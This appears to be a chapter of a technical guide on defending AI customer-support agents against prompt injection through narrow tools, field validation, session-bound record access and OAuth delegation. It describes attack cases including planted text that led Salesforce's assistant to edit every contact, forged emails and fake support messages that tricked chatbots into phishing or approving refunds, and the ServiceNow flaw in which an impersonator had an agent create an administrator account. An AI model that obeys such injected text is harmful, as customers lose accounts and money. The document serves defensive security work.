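Even for a single model, the rate at which attacks succeed depends on who is attacking and what counts as success. In a public contest run by Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 0.5%. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. In a different Gray Swan test that used stronger attacks, a single attempt succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

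Attacks designed for a particular kind of agent can succeed far more often than stock ones. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Mailbox Is Mine* that stock attacks on email agents succeeded 4.58% to 8.13% of the time, while an attack they designed for email succeeded in 73.54% of 480 trials. An agent that resists stock attacks may therefore still fail against an attacker who has studied the company's support desk.

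### Many attempts

The earlier example of a hundred chats, each with a 1% chance of success, follows a general formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a success rate of 0.5% and 500 attempts:

```
1 − (1 − 0.005)^500  =  1 − 0.995^500  ≈  0.92
```

Over 500 attempts, the attacker has about a 92% chance of getting through at least once, and the chance passes 50% at the 139th attempt. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, the chance over the same 500 attempts is still about 63%. Five hundred attempts is a small number for a company with a public chat window and millions of customers.

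This formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but published results show that they are not fully independent. The table compares the formula's prediction with what testers measured when they gave attackers several tries.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
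| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |

The measured rate is lower every time, and the gap for Opus 4.5 is very wide at 100 attempts. This is probably because an average combines easy targets with hard ones. Suppose that half of all support agents are immune to an attack and that it works on the other half 1% of the time. The average success rate is 0.5%, as before. But an attacker who makes 500 attempts on one agent chosen at random has only about a 50% chance of success, because no number of attempts will work on an immune agent. A milder version of this problem occurs when an attacker resends the same text to a model that always gives the same answer, since 500 copies amount to one attempt.

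Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that favour the attacker. The success rate rises as the attacker refines the wording. Once they find a version that works on one account, they can use it on the next thousand, so successes come in clusters instead of at a steady 0.5%. The company can counter this by blocking a caller after several suspicious requests.

Once an attacker has planted text in a record, they get another attempt every time an employee's session reads it, without doing any more work. These attempts are far from independent because they share the same wording, but employees ask different questions, and one of them may ask a question that makes the attack succeed. In Zenity's demonstration, one successful attempt was enough to change the email address of every contact.

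## Narrow tools and validated email and phone fields

Zenity's attack reached every contact because the company in its demonstration had given the agent a tool that could edit any of them. The utility's `update_contact` tool can also edit any contact. The utility can't make its model resist every attack, but it can control what its tools can do and which values they accept.

### Where to narrow an agent's authority

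The most basic decision is which tools the agent can see. This list can grow after the company has approved it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has approval to read a calendar and later gains access to email or payments without anyone deploying new code. They recommend a fresh approval whenever a company adds a tool or a tool's schema changes.

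A company can also make each tool available only for the step that needs it. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, describe agents that write a complete plan before carrying it out. If the plan is to add up some costs and email the total, the agent has only a calculator during the first step, so injected text can't make it send an email then. Dana's agent could search the support inbox without any write tool and receive one afterwards, so a stranger's message couldn't trigger a write while the agent was reading it. But Del Rosario and colleagues point out that a fixed plan doesn't protect the data passed from one step to the next, so the agent would still follow its plan and write the stranger's address into Dana's record.

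Limiting a function's argument to fixed options can prevent an attacker from supplying their own value. A function that sends password reset links could accept only "email on file" or "phone on file", so the link would go to the account owner whatever an attacker told the chatbot. This works whenever the correct value is already in the company's records. It wouldn't work for adding a customer's new email address, which the company doesn't have yet.

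Tools should also limit the data they return, because the model can copy anything it receives into its next call or reply. For most support questions, a lookup tool can report that an email address is on file without showing it. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest having a separate model, with no access to sensitive tools, read untrusted material and pass on only the information needed. After a write, the tool should return more detail, including the full address it stored, because Dana can't spot a wrong address if she sees only part of it.

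Surapani and colleagues argue that authority should narrow each time one agent delegates work to another, so a helper that only has to summarise a complaint shouldn't inherit permission to edit records. One way to do this is with macaroons, access tokens that a holder can restrict further before passing them on, for instance by adding an expiry time or a permitted recipient. The restrictions help only if the system that receives the token can interpret them.

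Ordinary credentials are too coarse for most of this. Surapani and colleagues note that a permission such as `email.send` lets an agent send email but doesn't specify to whom. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says more generally that credentials may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there.

### Splitting `update_contact`

The utility could replace its one broad tool with two narrow ones:

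```
change_email(new_email: string)
change_phone(new_phone: string)
```

Neither the email tool nor the phone tool takes a customer ID, because the company's code gets that from the login. With separate tools, the model no longer has to supply a phone number when Dana asks only for a new email address. Her old number stays on file, and the company can use it to warn her about the change. An attacker could call both tools in turn, so the company also needs a rule against changing both details within a short period.

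Neither tool accepts a list of customers. That restriction alone wouldn't have stopped Zenity's attack, in which the agent called a single-record tool over and over. The company's code has to limit how many records one conversation can change, and the limit should be one for a support chat.

The tools should also leave out fields that the task doesn't need. Programmers often build a tool by exposing an existing internal function, which may accept a dozen other fields, such as the billing name or a flag that marks an email address as verified. An attacker who can set that flag can get an address marked as verified without having access to its mailbox. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* advises developers to verify that each tool has "minimal and specific functionality".

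The database can enforce the same limits in case the tool's code has a bug. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator can give the email tool its own login with these permissions:

```
GRANT SELECT (customer_id), UPDATE (email)
  ON customers TO email_change_tool;
```

With this login, the tool can find a customer by number and change the email column, but it can't read or change anything else in the table. It can still change the email address of any customer, because the permission restricts columns and not rows.

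Narrow tools also make security rules easier to write. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that some agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and that security rules make little sense at that level because a click might do anything. A call to `change_email` has one meaning, so a company can write a rule about it. Narrow tools give the model a longer list to choose from and programmers more to maintain, but this is a minor drawback at a support desk with a dozen kinds of task.

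### Excessive agency

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of the most serious software risks, has a name for the flaw in the utility's original design. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever caused the model to go wrong. The definition therefore covers honest mistakes as well as attacks. OWASP identifies three root causes, and the utility has all of them:

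- **Excessive functionality.** The tool can replace a phone number when the customer has asked only for a new email address.
- **Excessive permissions.** The service account can edit every customer's record. OWASP gives the similar example of a tool that reads one user's documents through an account with access to everyone's.
- **Excessive autonomy.** The new address goes into the database without independent approval.

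Splitting the tool addresses the excessive functionality and some of the excessive permissions, but not the excessive autonomy. OWASP also recommends logging and rate limits, but lists them separately as measures that reduce the damage without preventing the problem.

In August 2026, OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth place to third on its list of risks for language model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection is still first, although it wouldn't make the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop injection, so fewer clear cases reach public databases. In the announcement of the new list (OWASP, 2026), Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury said that excessive agency is where expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Zenity has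 a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits the Instagram takeovers, where the harm came from what the support tool could do for a stranger.

### The Agents Rule of Two

About five months before Meta launched its support assistant, it published a simple test for agent designs. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

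- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change data or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs to read untrusted text, access something valuable, and cause effects outside the conversation shouldn't act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. The most serious injection attacks depend on all three of these abilities.

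The utility's agent has all three properties. It reads messages from strangers, works on customer records, and can change them. It would have the second property even if it couldn't read any records, because the customer database is a sensitive system.

The utility could remove any one of them. It could keep untrustworthy text away from the change by sending customers to a form on the ordinary account page, so the model never handles the new address. It could cut off access to customer records and let the agent answer only general questions. Or it could have the agent draft each change for an employee to approve, which keeps the service useful but takes staff time. Reading the inbox in one session and making the change in another wouldn't be enough by itself, because the address still has to pass between the sessions and may have come from the attacker.

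The rule is coarse because it counts both changing a preferred billing date and changing a recovery email address as changing data. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that users may approve warnings without reading them. Meta also says the rule supplements least privilege but doesn't replace it.

Instagram's recovery tool also had all three properties, so under the rule it needed a reliable check before it acted. Meta apparently had a check, the comparison with the address on file, but it didn't work. Following the rule would have led Meta to add a safeguard it already believed it had.

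### Five checks on a new value

`change_email` still has to accept free text. A list of permitted values can protect some fields, but no company can list its customers' future email addresses. What it can do is check each value in this order:

1. Type: is the value text?
2. Length: is it short enough to process?
3. Syntax: is it exactly one email address or phone number?
4. Canonical form: what is the standard way to write it, and does writing it that way reveal a problem?
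5. Meaning: is this the sort of address or number that belongs in the field?

The program checks length before syntax so that it doesn't have to parse input that might be a million characters long. It converts a phone number to a standard form before checking the country, which it might otherwise misread.

Some validation can happen while the model is writing the call. With schema-constrained output, the software running the model blocks any token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the schema. The finished call therefore has every required field, text where the schema requires text, and only listed options where the schema gives a list. A schema can also include a pattern that text must match. Labelling a field as an email address may achieve less than developers expect, because in the current JSON Schema standard that label is only an annotation by default, and validation software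 may ignore it.

The guarantee covers only the format. It doesn't establish that Dana gave this address or that the caller is allowed to change her record. If a customer might not have given a value, the schema should allow an empty one so that the model doesn't have to make one up. The function should repeat every check, because other programs may call it without going through the model.

### Email addresses

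Two internet standards define what an email address can look like. RFC 5321 covers how mail servers deliver messages, and RFC 5322 covers message format, including headers. RFC 5321 allows up to 64 bytes before the @ sign and 255 after it, but a separate limit caps the whole address at 254 bytes.

Email standards permit much more than most customers use. The part before the @ can be a quoted phrase with spaces. RFC 5322 also allows comments in parentheses, a display name before the address, and header fields that list several addresses. The HTML standard, which defines the email field in web forms, deliberately departs from RFC 5322 because the RFC's syntax is too permissive in some places and too strict in others.

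Comments in email addresses have caused security failures. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026), published by the bug bounty company Intigriti, describes a support agent that changed a phone number only after the caller entered a code from the owner's email, and that limited the number of guesses. When the researchers added a comment to the email address, the software treated it as a new address and allowed three more guesses. This works only if the system keeps the same code and still matches the altered address to the same account. In another case, the attacker authenticated as himself. The mail system ignored a comment in the email address, but the company's web software read part of the comment as a second address and returned the profile of that address's owner.

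Both failures happened because two programs read the same text differently. The company should parse the address once, reject anything unusual, and pass the result to every later program. For a contact field, that means accepting one plain address, with no comments, quotation marks or display name. Accepting two addresses would be especially dangerous because an attacker could add his own after Dana's, and she would still receive her mail with no sign that he was getting copies.

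Control characters, which are invisible codes such as line breaks, need the same treatment. Email headers use line breaks to separate one instruction from the next, so an address containing a line break could add a recipient to a message. The tool should reject such a value rather than silently remove the character, because removing it might join the remaining pieces into an address that nobody typed.

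The domain, the part of an email address after the @, ignores case. Before the @, RFC 5321 lets the receiving server treat `Dana` and `dana` as different mailboxes, though hardly any servers do. Providers differ more on tags such as `+bills`. Many deliver mail for `dana.new+bills@example.com` to `dana.new@example.com`, but others treat the two as separate mailboxes. If the company deleted the tag before sending, Dana's mail might go to someone else. If it counted every tagged version as a different person, one attacker could look like hundreds of customers. The company can avoid both problems by sending mail to the address as the customer typed it and using a simplified copy only to count attempts.

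Using a simplified copy of an email address to decide who receives a reset link is risky, because two different mailboxes may look the same after simplification. When the address a caller types appears to match the one on file, the company should send the link to the stored address, never to the typed one.

Lookalike letters are harder to handle. The Cyrillic letter а and the Latin letter a look the same in most fonts but are different characters. An attacker who alters an argument can put the Cyrillic letter in a domain he has registered, and Dana can read the whole confirmation without seeing anything wrong. Unicode normalisation, a standard way to merge different encodings of the same character, leaves these two letters distinct. The company can reject domains that mix alphabets. Rejecting every non-Latin letter would be simpler, but it would turn away customers whose real addresses contain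 them. Neither rule would catch a swap of `example.com` for `example.net`.

The last check is whether the address makes sense for this customer. A lookup can show whether the domain accepts mail, which catches some typing errors. The company should also refuse its own addresses. If a customer's recovery address were the support inbox, the agent would receive the reset messages. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe how an attacker can get such an agent to pass on a login code.

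### Phone numbers

Phone numbers have a cleaner standard. Under E.164, a number consists of a country code followed by a national number, with at most 15 digits in total, and is usually written with a plus sign in front. If the company knows that (202) 555-0142 is an American number, it can store the number as +12025550142. It can't do this with `555-0142`, the number in the utility's first tool call, because the area code is missing. The tool should return an error so that the agent asks for the area code. If the software guessed it from the customer's postal address, the company might text a stranger.

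A phone number can fit the E.164 format and still not exist. Each country has its own rules about lengths and prefixes, and a software library can check numbers against them. The library can often identify the type of number too, which is useful because many landlines can't receive texts and premium-rate lines charge extra. In the United States and Canada, landlines and mobiles share a number format, so the company needs a separate lookup service to tell them apart.

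Fraudsters can also make money from the texts themselves. When a company pays to send an international text, the network that delivers it receives part of the payment. In a fraud called SMS pumping, someone arranges to share that income for a block of phone numbers, then gets a company to send those numbers as many texts as possible. An agent that sends a code to any number a caller types is an easy target. At 10 cents a text, 50,000 texts would cost the utility $5,000. The fraudster doesn't need to enter the codes and may have no interest in anyone's account.

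Blocking premium-rate numbers won't stop this, because the fraud can use ordinary mobile numbers. A utility that serves one country can refuse foreign numbers by default and have employees handle customers who live abroad. It can also limit how many texts it sends to each caller and each block of similar numbers. These checks have to run before the utility texts a code to confirm that the customer controls the number, because the fraudster earns money as soon as the text goes out.

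### Text that someone else will read later

A value can be harmless when it enters the database and cause trouble when another program reads it. RFC 5321 allows `"refund approved by manager"@example.com` as an email address. An employee's agent that summarises the account would read those words alongside the real notes, much as Salesforce's assistant read the planted subject lines in Zenity's demonstration. Rejecting quoted addresses prevents this in the email field, but free-text fields such as account notes remain vulnerable because they have to allow ordinary sentences.

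Staff screens have a similar weakness. If a web page inserts a stored value without marking it as plain text, the employee's browser may run part of it as code. Spreadsheets can treat a cell that starts with an equals or plus sign as a formula, and a correctly written E.164 number starts with a plus sign. The tool that accepts the value can't make it safe for every program that will later display it, so each of those programs has to encode the value safely for its own format.

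An employee who approves an agent's work may not see the same input the model received. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe emails with one version for the person and another for the agent, and emails that hide instructions in transparent text. In another of their examples, an attacker typed lines that a staff console displayed as if they were an earlier message from the support team, and the agent treated them as approval for a $4,200 refund. A reviewer should therefore see the exact text that the model received and who really sent it.

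### Six values and five checks

The table shows what happens to six values, treating the example domains as real. A dash means the check doesn't run because the value has already failed.

| Value | Type | Length | Syntax | Canonical form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number 40117, where the email tool expects text | Fails | – | – | – | – |
| An email address with 300 letters before the @ | Passes | Fails | – | – | – |
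| `dana.new@example.com, billing@example.net` | Passes | Passes | Fails: two addresses | – | – |
| `dana.new@exаmple.com`, with a Cyrillic а in the domain | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails: mixed alphabets | – |
| `+44 909 879 0123`, a British premium-rate number | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails: wrong type of number |
| `dana.new@example.net`, a mailbox that belongs to an attacker | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

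The attacker's address passes every check, and stricter rules wouldn't help, since an attacker can always register an address that satisfies them. Many honest mistakes also pass. If the model drops a digit from an American phone number, the number is too short to pass, but dropping a letter from Dana's email address usually produces another valid address.

### Chatbots that email transcripts

Companies may apply these checks to customer records but overlook other functions that take an email address. Most chatbots offer to email a copy of the conversation, and many send it to whatever address the visitor types. Since the visitor also writes part of the conversation, a stranger can make the company send a phishing message from its own support address. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that most security teams would consider this worth knowing about but not urgent.

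The risk is more serious when people can continue the chat by email. One chatbot identified people by the email's sender line, which is easy to forge. The researchers wrote to it in a victim's name, and it sent the victim a phishing message from the support address. They warn that a chatbot with the same weakness might also be able to edit profile details or disclose billing statements. In some cases, the chatbot replied to everyone on the forged email, so an attacker who copied himself in could receive the private reply. His address then reached the outgoing message without anyone typing it into the chat.

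Even a genuine email from the customer may contain someone else's instruction. In another attack they describe, the attacker forges the company's support address and emails a customer whose out-of-office reply is on. The automatic reply repeats the attacker's subject line, so the support agent receives a real email from the customer containing a request the customer never made.

De Ceukelaire presented this work at the DEF CON security conference in 2026. Over a few weekends, the research earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report security flaws. The write-up doesn't include the number of chatbots that were sound, so readers can't tell how common these flaws are, but the payments suggest that companies accepted at least some of them as real. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) advises companies to list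 every action their chatbot can perform, including emailing a transcript, because each one needs its own check.

The transcript tool doesn't need an email address argument. It can use the address on file for a logged-in customer, and an anonymous visitor can download the conversation. If the company wants to let visitors type an address, it can send a fixed message with a link to the transcript, so that a stranger can't control the text of an email the company sends.

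## Tying each change to the user's identity

An attacker's own email address passes every format check, so the utility also has to control whose record a new address goes into. The main rule is that the company's code identifies the record from the authenticated session, never from an argument the model supplies. A session is the server's way of remembering a login. After Dana signs in, her browser sends a long random token with each chat message, and the server matches that token to customer 40117. Nothing typed into the chat or read by the agent can change that result.

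### Taking the customer ID away from the model

Reduced to email addresses, the code behind the utility's first tool looked like this:

```
def change_email(customer_id, new_email):
    db.execute("UPDATE customers SET email = %s WHERE customer_id = %s",
               [new_email, customer_id])
```

The narrower tool gets the ID from the session:

```
def change_email(new_email, session):
    db.execute("UPDATE customers SET email = %s WHERE customer_id = %s",
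               [new_email, session.customer_id])
```

The schema that the model receives lists only `new_email`, and the runtime adds `session` when it runs the call. The runtime should also reject any argument that isn't in the schema. Otherwise, in some programming languages, a `session` argument that the model made up could replace the real one.

In the earlier example, a man asked the agent to put his email address on account 40117. If he has logged in as himself, the agent can only put his address on his own account. If he hasn't logged in, the tool has no record to change and returns an error. The model no longer chooses the record, so he can't change someone else's account by persuading it.

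Some customers have several accounts, perhaps one for a house and one for a shop, so the model has to pick one. The code can look up which accounts belong to the login and offer the model only those. It should then check the model's choice against the same list before changing the record.

The company should also start a new conversation whenever the login changes. If Dana signs out on a shared computer and her brother signs in, the tool will use his account, but the model may still have her details from the old messages.

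### The same rule in the database

The utility's database login for the email tool can change only the email column, but it can do so for every customer. PostgreSQL's row-level security adds a condition that each row has to meet:

```
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_record ON customers
  TO email_change_tool
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id', true));
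```

For each request, the company's code stores the ID from the session in `app.customer_id` and then makes the change:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT set_config('app.customer_id', '40117', true);
UPDATE customers SET email = 'dana.new@example.com';
COMMIT;
```

The programmer who wrote this update forgot to specify a customer. The policy limits the change to Dana's row; without it, the update would put her email address in every customer's record. If the code never sets the ID, no row matches, so nothing changes. PostgreSQL doesn't treat that as an error, so the tool has to check that exactly one row changed before the agent tells Dana the update worked.

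The final `true` in `set_config` makes the ID expire when the transaction ends. Without it, the next customer's request could run with Dana's ID, because programs reuse database connections.

By default, the policy doesn't apply to the table's owner, so the tool has to log in as a different user. Anyone who can run their own SQL through the tool's login can also set `app.customer_id` to any value. Row-level security therefore protects against programmers' mistakes, but it won't stop an agent that writes its own database queries from reaching other customers' records.

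### Which records and which fields

OWASP keeps a separate list of risks for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call each other. The first risk in the 2023 edition is broken object level authorisation, where an object is something like a customer record. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* describes an attack in which someone replaces the ID of their own record with another person's, and the API accepts the request without checking permissions. Consecutive IDs make this easier, since customer 40118 can guess that 40117 exists.

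The flaw is very common, according to *API1:2023 オブジェクトレベル認可の不備 (Broken Object Level Authorization)*, a Japanese translation of OWASP's text. Servers usually don't fully track what each client is doing, so they rely on the IDs that clients send. OWASP tells developers to check authorisation wherever an API receives an ID and acts on it. This advice matters more when the client is an agent, because strangers can influence which ID the model sends.

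Semgrep's *The OWASP API Security Top Ten* recommends using random record IDs and blocking the IP address of anyone who sends an ID the company never issued. Random IDs are harder to guess, but an agent sees real ones in its tool results and may repeat them. Blocking could backfire because all of the agent's calls come from the company's own server, so if the model made up one ID, the company would block its own support desk.

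A customer with access to a record shouldn't necessarily be able to change everything in it. Third on OWASP's list is broken object property level authorisation, which concerns individual fields. APIs routinely grant access to an entire object without restricting which fields a user can read or modify, according to Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Broken Object Property Level Authorization?* Barracuda's *OWASP Top 10 API security risks* (2023) explains that OWASP combined two older entries: excessive data exposure, which concerns reading, and mass assignment, which concerns writing. The utility's rules for each field might look like this:

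| Field | Customer, own record | Billing employee |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred billing date | Read and change | Read and change |
| Email address | Read, and change after further proof of identity | Read |
| Tariff | Read | Read and change |
| "Email verified" flag | No access | Read |

Only the code that checks a customer's mailbox can set the flag. The company should refuse access to any field its rules don't list, so that new fields stay closed until the company decides who may change them.

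### A shared login or a token for each user

Everything so far depends on the tool's own code. If another team or company runs the customer database as a separate service, every request arrives under the same service account, so the database can't link a request to change record 40118 to Dana's conversation.

The alternative is a delegated token. OAuth, a widely used authorisation standard, lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password. The program receives an access token that identifies the user and lists the program's permissions, often called scopes. The records service can then refuse any change outside Dana's record, even if the tool's code has a bug.

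*Confused Deputies in Slack*, a poster by Beede at the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes a month of attacks by security testers on two agents that employees used in the workplace chat service Slack. One agent helped with IT and security, and the other helped programmers. The agents acted with the rights of over-privileged service accounts instead of those of the employee who made the request. The testers also got an agent to reveal part of a service account's credentials and to post a phishing message in a channel that all staff could read. The work shows that these failures occur in real deployments, but the published abstract gives no success rates.

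Delegated tokens would address the first of these problems. Beede also found a problem that is harder to fix, in which an agent leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data in Slack threads with several participants. Even if the agent reads an inbox with the right person's token, everyone in the thread can see its reply. A company has to decide whose authority applies in a shared conversation and who may see the result. The simplest solution for a support desk is to allow only one customer per conversation.

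Tokens also have to stop working when the user withdraws access. In Beede's tests, GitHub access continued after someone explicitly disconnected it. Tokens that expire within minutes limit this failure, though they make overnight jobs harder to run. An attacker who steals a token can use it until it expires, so the runtime should keep tokens out of the model's prompt, where a prompt injection could make the model output them.

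### Exchanging Dana's token for a narrower one

Dana's login token is for the utility's website and may let her do anything on her account page. The agent needs much less. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define a way to exchange one token for another, which works here as follows:

1. Dana logs in, and the authorisation server, which issues tokens, gives the website a token that identifies her.
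2. The agent's runtime sends the authorisation server Dana's token and a token of its own. It asks for permission to change contact details at the records service.
3. The authorisation server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may do this for Dana.
4. If so, it issues a new, short-lived token for the records service.
5. The runtime sends the new token with the tool call, and the records service takes the customer from the token.

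The main contents of the new token might be:

```
{ "sub": "customer-40117",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "https://records.utility.example",
  "scope": "contact:change" }
```

Here `sub` identifies Dana, `act` identifies the agent acting for her, and `aud` identifies the only service that should accept the token. Jones and colleagues call this delegation. Their standard also allows impersonation, in which the token leaves out the agent and the records service can't distinguish its requests from Dana's. Delegation is better for contact fields because the records service can accept a new billing date from the agent but require Dana to change her recovery email herself. It can also log which of them made each change.

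The scope `contact:change` still doesn't specify which change Dana wants. RFC 9396, an OAuth standard from 2023, allows a program to request permission for something much more specific. The request includes a list of details in a format that each service defines, such as a payment of a certain amount to a certain recipient. For Dana, it could be:

```
"authorization_details": [
  { "type": "contact_change",
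    "actions": ["replace_email"],
    "new_email": "dana.new@example.com" }
]
```

The authorisation server can show Dana this address on its own page, outside the chat, and ask her to approve it. The records service then compares the address in the token with the one in the tool call. If an injection changes `example.com` to `example.net` after she approves, the two won't match and the service will refuse the write. If the model already had the wrong address when it made the request, the approval page would show that address, and Dana would have to notice the error. This extra step is best kept for contact details and similar fields.

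### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose current specification is dated 28 July 2026. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes OAuth-based authorisation optional, so a server can follow the specification without receiving a token that identifies the user. A server that runs as a local program gets its credentials from its environment instead, and those credentials could be a shared login.

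When a web-based server supports authorisation, the agent's software must send a token with every request. The server must verify that the token is meant for it and reject any that isn't. It can also refuse a call and list the scopes the call needs, which it may work out from the call's arguments.

The server also mustn't forward the token it receives. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token for any other service the server calls. Forwarding the token would be an easy way to identify Dana to the records service, but that service might wrongly treat the token as already checked, and its logs might attribute the request to the wrong program.

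Token exchange would let the records service identify Dana without a forwarded token, but MCP's list of underlying standards includes neither RFC 8693 nor RFC 9396. MCP's ban on forwarding tokens also doesn't stop a server from using a service account for the second call, so a company could follow all of these rules and still build a confused deputy.

The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol itself. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) suggests that servers needing to remember something, such as a shopping cart, give the model an identifier to pass back as an argument. An attacker who obtains another customer's identifier could try to use it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers to treat possession of such an identifier as authentication. It applies the central rule here too, recommending that servers tie the identifier to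 a user ID "derived from the verified token rather than supplied by the client".

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorisation in this revision of MCP and finds no fundamentally new concepts. Most clarify how software and authorisation servers should identify each other. The company still has to decide which customer's record a call may change.

### When one agent hands work to another

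Suppose the utility's support agent asks a second agent to summarise Dana's billing history. The second agent should receive only the permissions that appear in all of these sets:

```
what the first agent may do for Dana
  ∩ what the company permits the second agent to do
  ∩ what the summary needs
```

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. The company's own limits belong in the calculation because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, a user may ask for something company policy prohibits, and a company may offer tools that a particular user isn't allowed to use. In Dana's case, authority shrinks at each step:

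| Holder | What the token allows |
|---|---|
| Dana's browser | Everything on her account page |
| Support agent | Read her bills and change her contact details |
| Summarising agent | Read her last 12 bills |

If an attacker takes control of the summarising agent, the agent can misuse those bills but can't change her email address. It could still put the attacker's address in its summary, and the support agent, which can change her email, might use that address.

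A token can record the whole chain by placing one `act` inside another. But under RFC 8693, a service bases its decision on the user and the current agent, and treats earlier agents as background information. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the chain from one exchange to the next, and proposes six ways to do so.

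*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) identifies a similar gap in how OAuth tokens represent an agent that acts for a person. It proposes separate fields for the person who gave permission, the agent using it and the registered software. Both documents are drafts, so a company that passes tokens between different suppliers' agents should test what each supplier checks.

### When ServiceNow accepted an email address as proof

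All of these safeguards assume that the system has identified the user correctly. In October 2025, ServiceNow, whose software many large companies use for IT support and other internal services, fixed a flaw (CVE-2025-12420) that broke this assumption. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found it in the part of the software that connects outside chat services such as Slack to ServiceNow's chatbot.

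ServiceNow had to verify which program sent an incoming message and which user it came from. The program had to present a secret, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. To identify the user, the system accepted an email address, which doesn't prove identity because other people know it. Anyone who had the secret could therefore pose as an employee by supplying that employee's address, without a password or a second factor.

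AppOmni thought the impersonation would have done little damage on its own. But the chatbot could also start AI agents, and ServiceNow supplied one that could create records in any table. Costello posed as an administrator and had this agent create a new account and give it administrator rights. He then set a password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in.

The agent asked for confirmation before each step. It sent its requests to an address the attacker couldn't read, but the attacker could still send an approval, and the system accepted it as the administrator's.

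AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. Within a week, ServiceNow had replaced the shared secret and removed the agent. GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), the public record of the flaw, appeared on 12 January. It gives ServiceNow's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and classifies the weakness as running with unnecessary privileges.

That record also includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that listed no exploitation. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) also reported no known attacks. The lack of reported attacks is only moderately reassuring, because Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs don't show whether someone impersonated the user. He suggests looking for administrator activity from an unfamiliar IP address.

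AppOmni, which sells a product for securing ServiceNow's agents, calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The public record describes it in milder terms: an attacker can impersonate a user and do whatever that user is entitled to do. If that user is an administrator, the attacker can do nearly everything. Using the session to determine which record to change wouldn't have helped, because the session would have identified the impersonated user.

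### Callers without a login

When someone who hasn't logged in asks to change an email address, the utility's agent has no session to identify which record to change. It can still answer general questions, but it shouldn't have access to any write tools. Most callers can log in and continue.

People who can't log in are often the ones who need help most. The company can let them type a customer number or email address to say which account they mean, as long as its code doesn't treat this as proof of who they are. The reply should be the same whether or not the account exists, so that strangers can't use the chat to find out who is a customer.

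If the caller proves their identity through account recovery, ordinary code can create a temporary session for that one account. The model shouldn't be able to create the session or decide whether the proof is good enough. The session should allow only the recovery and end soon afterwards.

Phone calls need the same treatment, because callers can fake their caller ID and anyone who finds an old bill can read out the customer number.

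### Staff and carers

An employee's login doesn't identify the customer whose record the agent is changing. Many employees are allowed to open any customer's record, so an agent whose permissions depend only on the employee's job title has access to all of them, as in Zenity's attack on Salesforce's assistant.

The company can restrict the agent to the customer whose case the employee has opened. The employee clicks on the case, and the company's code passes that customer's ID to the tool. Planted text could still lead the agent to change that customer's details, but the agent couldn't change another customer's details unless the employee opened another case. The company can also check whether the employee is working on the case.

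A carer needs a different arrangement. Take a daughter who manages her elderly father's account. If the utility offers no way to do this, she will probably log in with his password, and the company won't be able to tell them apart. It would be better to give her a login of her own and store a permission such as this:

```
{ "acts_for": "customer-40117",
  "person": "customer-52206",
  "may": ["read bills", "pay bills", "change billing date"],
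  "until": "2027-10-01" }
```

After a customer logs in to the utility's website, she can choose between her own account and her father's, and the company's code checks that she has permission before each call. If the utility uses delegated tokens, the authorisation server has to check her permission before it issues one. The token would identify her father as the customer and the agent as the current actor, so the records service wouldn't take her role into account when deciding whether to allow the request.

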